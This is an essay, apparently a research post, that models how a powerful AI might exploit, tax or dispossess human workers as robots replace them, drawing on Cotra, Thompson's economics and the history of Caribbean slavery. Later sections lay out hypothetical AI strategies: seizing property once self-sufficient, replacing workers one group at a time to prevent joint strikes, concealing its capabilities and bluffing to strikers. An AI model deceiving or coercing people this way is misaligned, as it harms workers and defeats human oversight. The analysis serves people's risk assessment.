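If all of an AI's workers stopped work at once, it might use the stoppage to build machines that could do their jobs. Historical masters could rarely expect to replace their workers this way. A sugar planter expected his heirs to need field hands too, which gave him some reason to care whether there would be any. An AI might expect to need people for only a few more years. That could change how it treated them and how long they could safely wait before resisting.

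### What human labor is worth at each stage

Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes three milestones between today's economy and one that would do better without people. She defines them by what would happen if all the humans, or all the AIs, in a sector suddenly stopped working.

| Stage | If all the humans stopped | What their work is worth to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Output falls to zero | Everything depends on it |
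| Adequacy | Output collapses, but machines still produce a little | Most of what the AI has, but not its survival |
| Parity | Output falls, but by less than if the AIs stopped | A substantial share of output |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Less than it costs to keep the workers |

Machines can be extremely valuable long before they reach adequacy. Cotra's example is farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and other machinery, even though these machines still need people to run them.

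At parity, people would still do many important tasks better than machines. At supremacy, they would be like a chess player who teams up with a computer and can avoid losing to another computer only by playing every move his own computer suggests.

Cotra expects AI research to pass these milestones first. In 2026, she thought it would probably reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, would follow as companies built enough robots. Research staff would therefore lose their leverage before miners and line workers did.

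AI would become self-sufficient, able to keep going if everyone died, at about the time that production reached adequacy. It could then survive a total strike, but it would lose nearly everything and have to rebuild slowly. A very patient AI might accept that loss in exchange for never needing people again.

### Four reasons a powerful AI might hold back

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about patience. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that doesn't care about people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. He then weakens the people's position in four steps.

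At first, people can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so only if punishing the theft would cost them less than tolerating it. If punishing an $8 million theft required blackouts that cost $20 million, people would tolerate the theft, so the AI would steal.

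Next, Thompson assumes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, and they leave for good if the AI takes everything. A patient AI takes only part of their output so that they will stay.

In the third step, the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go. They would produce less if they expected to lose everything, so a patient AI taxes them lightly enough that they keep working, and gives them nothing in return. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator might steal less than a passing bandit.

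The AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI can ignore them or pay them in advance to make zinc. If the zinc is worth 6 to the AI and its best alternative is worth 5, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a sixth.

This last step assumes that the AI can take what people have made but cannot force them to make more. Masters did force people to produce. Thompson treats slavery as a variation on taxing. He argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if these raised their output over time, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. But planters often used the whip because it raised output.

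### When taxing pays better than taking everything

Thompson's condition for taxing uses three amounts:

- *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything now.
- *T* is what it gets each period by taxing.
- *s* is what it gets in each later period if it has already taken everything and people produce much less.

*S* is larger than *T*, and *T* is larger than *s*. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to next period's gain relative to today's. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

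Taxing forever is worth:

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ)

Taking everything now is worth:

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets today by taking everything. The left side is the discounted value of what it gives up by not waiting until next period.

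Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1. The condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. With a δ of 0.95, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 29.

Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient because it can have backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns against one proposed safety measure, designing AIs to care only about the near future so that they have less reason to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to hold back.

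### Adding a chance of replacement

In Thompson's calculation, people's work keeps its value forever. The following extension, which is not in his paper, adds a chance *q* each year that machines make human work permanently worthless. The AI can then count on next year's gain only if people's work still has value, so δ(1 − *q*) replaces δ:

δ(1 − *q*)(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The table keeps the same amounts and a δ of 0.95.

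| Yearly chance of replacement, *q* | δ(1 − *q*) | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 80 | 29 | Taxes |
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 27.6 | 15.9 | Taxes |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 9.3 | 11.3 | Takes everything |

The AI stops holding back when *q* reaches about 0.3, which means roughly even odds of replacing its workers within two years. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are much longer. Even odds within ten years would make *q* about 0.07, and Lee's median of fifty years would make it about 0.014. With these invented amounts, either forecast would have the AI hold back for now. But *q* would probably rise as robots improved, so people would be in the most danger near the end of the AI's dependence on them.

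The chance that people will shut the AI down has the same effect as the chance of replacement. An AI that expected people to find and delete it within months would have little reason to protect next year's output, no matter how long its files could last.

The extension also assumes that the AI wants only what people produce. Land, power plants and chips would still be valuable after human labor stopped being valuable, so the AI could tax people until it no longer needed them and then seize their property. If that property was worth 10 to the AI, waiting would be worth about 18 even with a *q* of 0.4, compared with 11 for taking everything immediately. An AI might therefore treat people well while it needed them and still plan to take their property afterwards.

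### How planters treated workers they could replace

Caribbean planters could also replace their workers, though with other people rather than machines. Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* (1983) explains that raising an enslaved child in Jamaica generally cost more than buying a captive from Africa. So many people died there that the island needed about 575,000 new laborers in the eighteenth century to increase its enslaved population by about 250,000.

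In terms of Thompson's model, cheap captives raised *s*, because a planter who worked people to death could buy others and keep producing. If *s* is 3 instead of 1, the planter holds back only if his discount factor is at least 0.86. If *s* reaches 4, even a perfectly patient planter gains nothing by holding back. Robots would raise *s* for an AI in the same way, even while they could do only part of the work.

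Records from Worthy Park, a Jamaican sugar estate, show how deadly slavery could be when workers were cheap to replace. The estate had 43 births and 74 deaths between 1783 and 1791. Then the revolt in Saint-Domingue drove up sugar and coffee prices, and the estate bought 144 people in 1792 alone. From 1792 to 1796 there were 48 births and 137 deaths. Almost a quarter of the newcomers died within three years.

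As captives became more expensive, planters had more reason to protect the people they owned. In *Gold versus Life*, Radburn and Roberts write that many planters hired "jobbing gangs," enslaved workers who belonged to someone else, to dig the holes for planting sugarcane. Each person was supposed to dig about a hundred holes a day, moving eleven tons of soil. By the last decades before 1807, as many as a tenth of enslaved people in the British Caribbean may have worked in these gangs.

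Planters spared the workers whose deaths would cost them money and hired gangs of enslaved people from other owners for the deadliest job. Those owners were usually poorer white men who worked people relentlessly and used the profits to buy more of them. An AI might similarly look after chip engineers it expected to need for ten years while wearing out miners it expected to replace in two.

### What changed as the slave trade closed

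When abolitionists began to threaten Britain's slave trade in 1788, planters tried to raise the birth rate among the people they enslaved and bought as many captives as they could. A Jamaican law of 1788 rewarded overseers with twenty shillings for every child who survived to twelve months. Paton reports in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807* (2007) that Jamaica later exempted women with six living children from hard labor, and that the Leeward Islands limited women to light work from the fifth month of pregnancy. In the 1790s, British ships carried more than 400,000 captives across the Atlantic, more than in any other decade.

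Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Paton argues that planters then drove enslaved people harder, because they wanted to extract as much work as possible while they still legally owned them. Jamaica's exports fell less than its enslaved population did, so output per worker rose, with few improvements in technology. If the ban had only made workers harder to replace, planters should have treated them better. Paton's account fits the extension to Thompson's model, in which owners who expect to have workers for less time may drive them harder, even if more workers are lost as a result.

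Other explanations are possible. Paton notes that many estates were deeply in debt. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* describes an economic account in which both falling sugar prices and the prospect of emancipation kept owners from improving conditions. Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, says historians still disagree about whether conditions had improved since the late eighteenth century.

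Estimates for earlier decades also conflict. Burnard (2023), in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, calculates that the yearly excess of deaths over births in Jamaica rose from 2.5 percent of the enslaved population in 1726–50 to 3.4 percent in 1751–75. Sheridan's estimates for roughly the same periods fall from 3.5 to 2.7 percent.

The clearest parallel with an AI that expects to replace its workers is the apprenticeship system that followed slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies in 1834. Most of the enslaved people there became "apprentices," who had to keep working for their former owners for a limited number of years. Their youngest children became free immediately, so planters no longer gained future workers by giving mothers time to care for them. Many planters tried to send women who had earned lighter duties back to the cane fields.

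In May 1836, four Jamaican women who each had at least six children appeared before a magistrate for staying away from work for two weeks. He ordered them to do fairly light tasks, and three refused. He sent them to solitary confinement for seven days, and they refused again when they came out. The planters' earlier concessions had lasted only as long as the planters benefited from them, but the women had come to see lighter work as their right.

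### Would people still be worth feeding?

Thompson argues that an AI could benefit from human labor even if it were better than people at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by specializing in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI could use an hour of computing either to make 10 kilograms of zinc or to do research worth $1,000. Each kilogram of zinc would then cost it $100 in lost research. A human worker might make only one kilogram an hour, but if she would accept $5 for it, the AI would save $95 by buying from her.

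Comparative advantage does not guarantee her a wage she can live on. If computing became so cheap that the AI gave up only $2 of research for each kilogram, it would pay her no more than $2 an hour. If her food, housing and electricity cost $4 an hour, she could not survive on that wage, and an AI that owned her would lose money by feeding her. Cotra uses "supremacy" for the stage at which people are no longer worth the cost of their food and the trouble of dealing with them.

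Masters made the same calculation about people who were too old or sick to work. In 1782, when Virginia made it easier for owners to free slaves, it required them to support anyone they freed who was over 45 or in poor health. Otherwise, owners could have freed people to stop feeding them.

Economists disagree about whether human work must lose its value. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as tasks of different complexity, with machines gradually taking over harder ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages may rise forever, but if machines eventually do everything, wages collapse. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people would keep an advantage in some jobs even if AI outperformed them at all mental and physical work. But such jobs would give people power over an AI only if the AI wanted the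 results. Audiences might always pay to see human actors, for example, but a strike by those actors would put no pressure on an AI that had no use for theater.

Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, and that people might pay it to limit any harm it caused. But an AI that no longer needed workers could still want the land and electricity they used. People could pay it only with something it wanted and could not simply take.

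### What people lose when their work stops mattering

People could also lose their power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labor. Even brutal regimes have depended on human participation, which limited what they could do. If companies and governments could replace workers, soldiers and officials with AI, they would have less reason to meet people's needs.

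Workers would probably lose their wages first. They have received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century, and most people can buy things only because they earn wages. Strikes would lose their force because employers could replace strikers with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, so it would have less reason to give them a say.

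Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable, living on investments or government payments, while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. Or they might become unable to afford necessities, even in a booming economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Even comfortable people could be insecure, because those living on payments would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped.

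Some of these losses could begin before machines were ready. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI may soon have. That could briefly help the remaining workers by making them harder to replace. For example, if young people stopped training as electrical line workers because they expected robots to take the job, an AI whose robots arrived late would have to rely on fewer and older crews in the meantime.

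### Why workers would have to act early

Workers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to strike that most enslaved people lacked, because their bargaining power will soon disappear. Suppose a general strike would stop all of an AI's production this year but only a quarter of it in three years. The workers would probably get better terms now. The AI could offer them good terms to prevent a strike, but it would have little reason to honor the deal once it could do without them. Political scientists give a similar explanation for why a declining country may attack a rising one that sincerely offers peace.

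In October 2024, about 45,000 US dockworkers used their bargaining power while they still had it, closing ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and a contract the following year continued to bar fully automated equipment. Their employers needed the ports open, but the dockworkers also had a union and legal protection, which workers under a hostile AI might lack even if the AI needed their labor.

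An AI could weaken this incentive by replacing one group at a time. Grid workers who expected to keep their jobs for another ten years might not strike to help data center technicians who had only one year left. By the time the AI was ready to replace the grid workers, no technicians would be left to strike with them. The AI could also start with workers at the chokepoints, even if replacing others first would be cheaper.

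An AI could also hide how soon it could manage without human workers. Cotra thinks people would have trouble noticing adequacy, because nobody would hand a whole sector over to AI when it could only just manage. An AI could call its robots assistants, exaggerate their failures and keep people in jobs it no longer needed them to do. If workers went on strike anyway, it would have reason to bluff that it could already manage without them.

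Large numbers of robots would be hard to hide. At Epoch AI's estimated limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, building one for each of 30 million workers would take sixty years, although manufacturers might remove that limit. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee suggest tracking the robots' numbers, cost and ease of repair, as well as how automated chip factories and power plants have become. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

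If an AI needed years to replace its workers with machines, the workers would have years of warning. During that time, the AI would be in a weaker position than a master whose workers faced no such deadline. Once its machines could do everything, it would have no workers to lose and would be in a stronger position than any master.

Workers might get much less warning if the AI did not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a highly intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right, the decisive work could take place in a few laboratories, and the people doing it might not know they were building their replacements.
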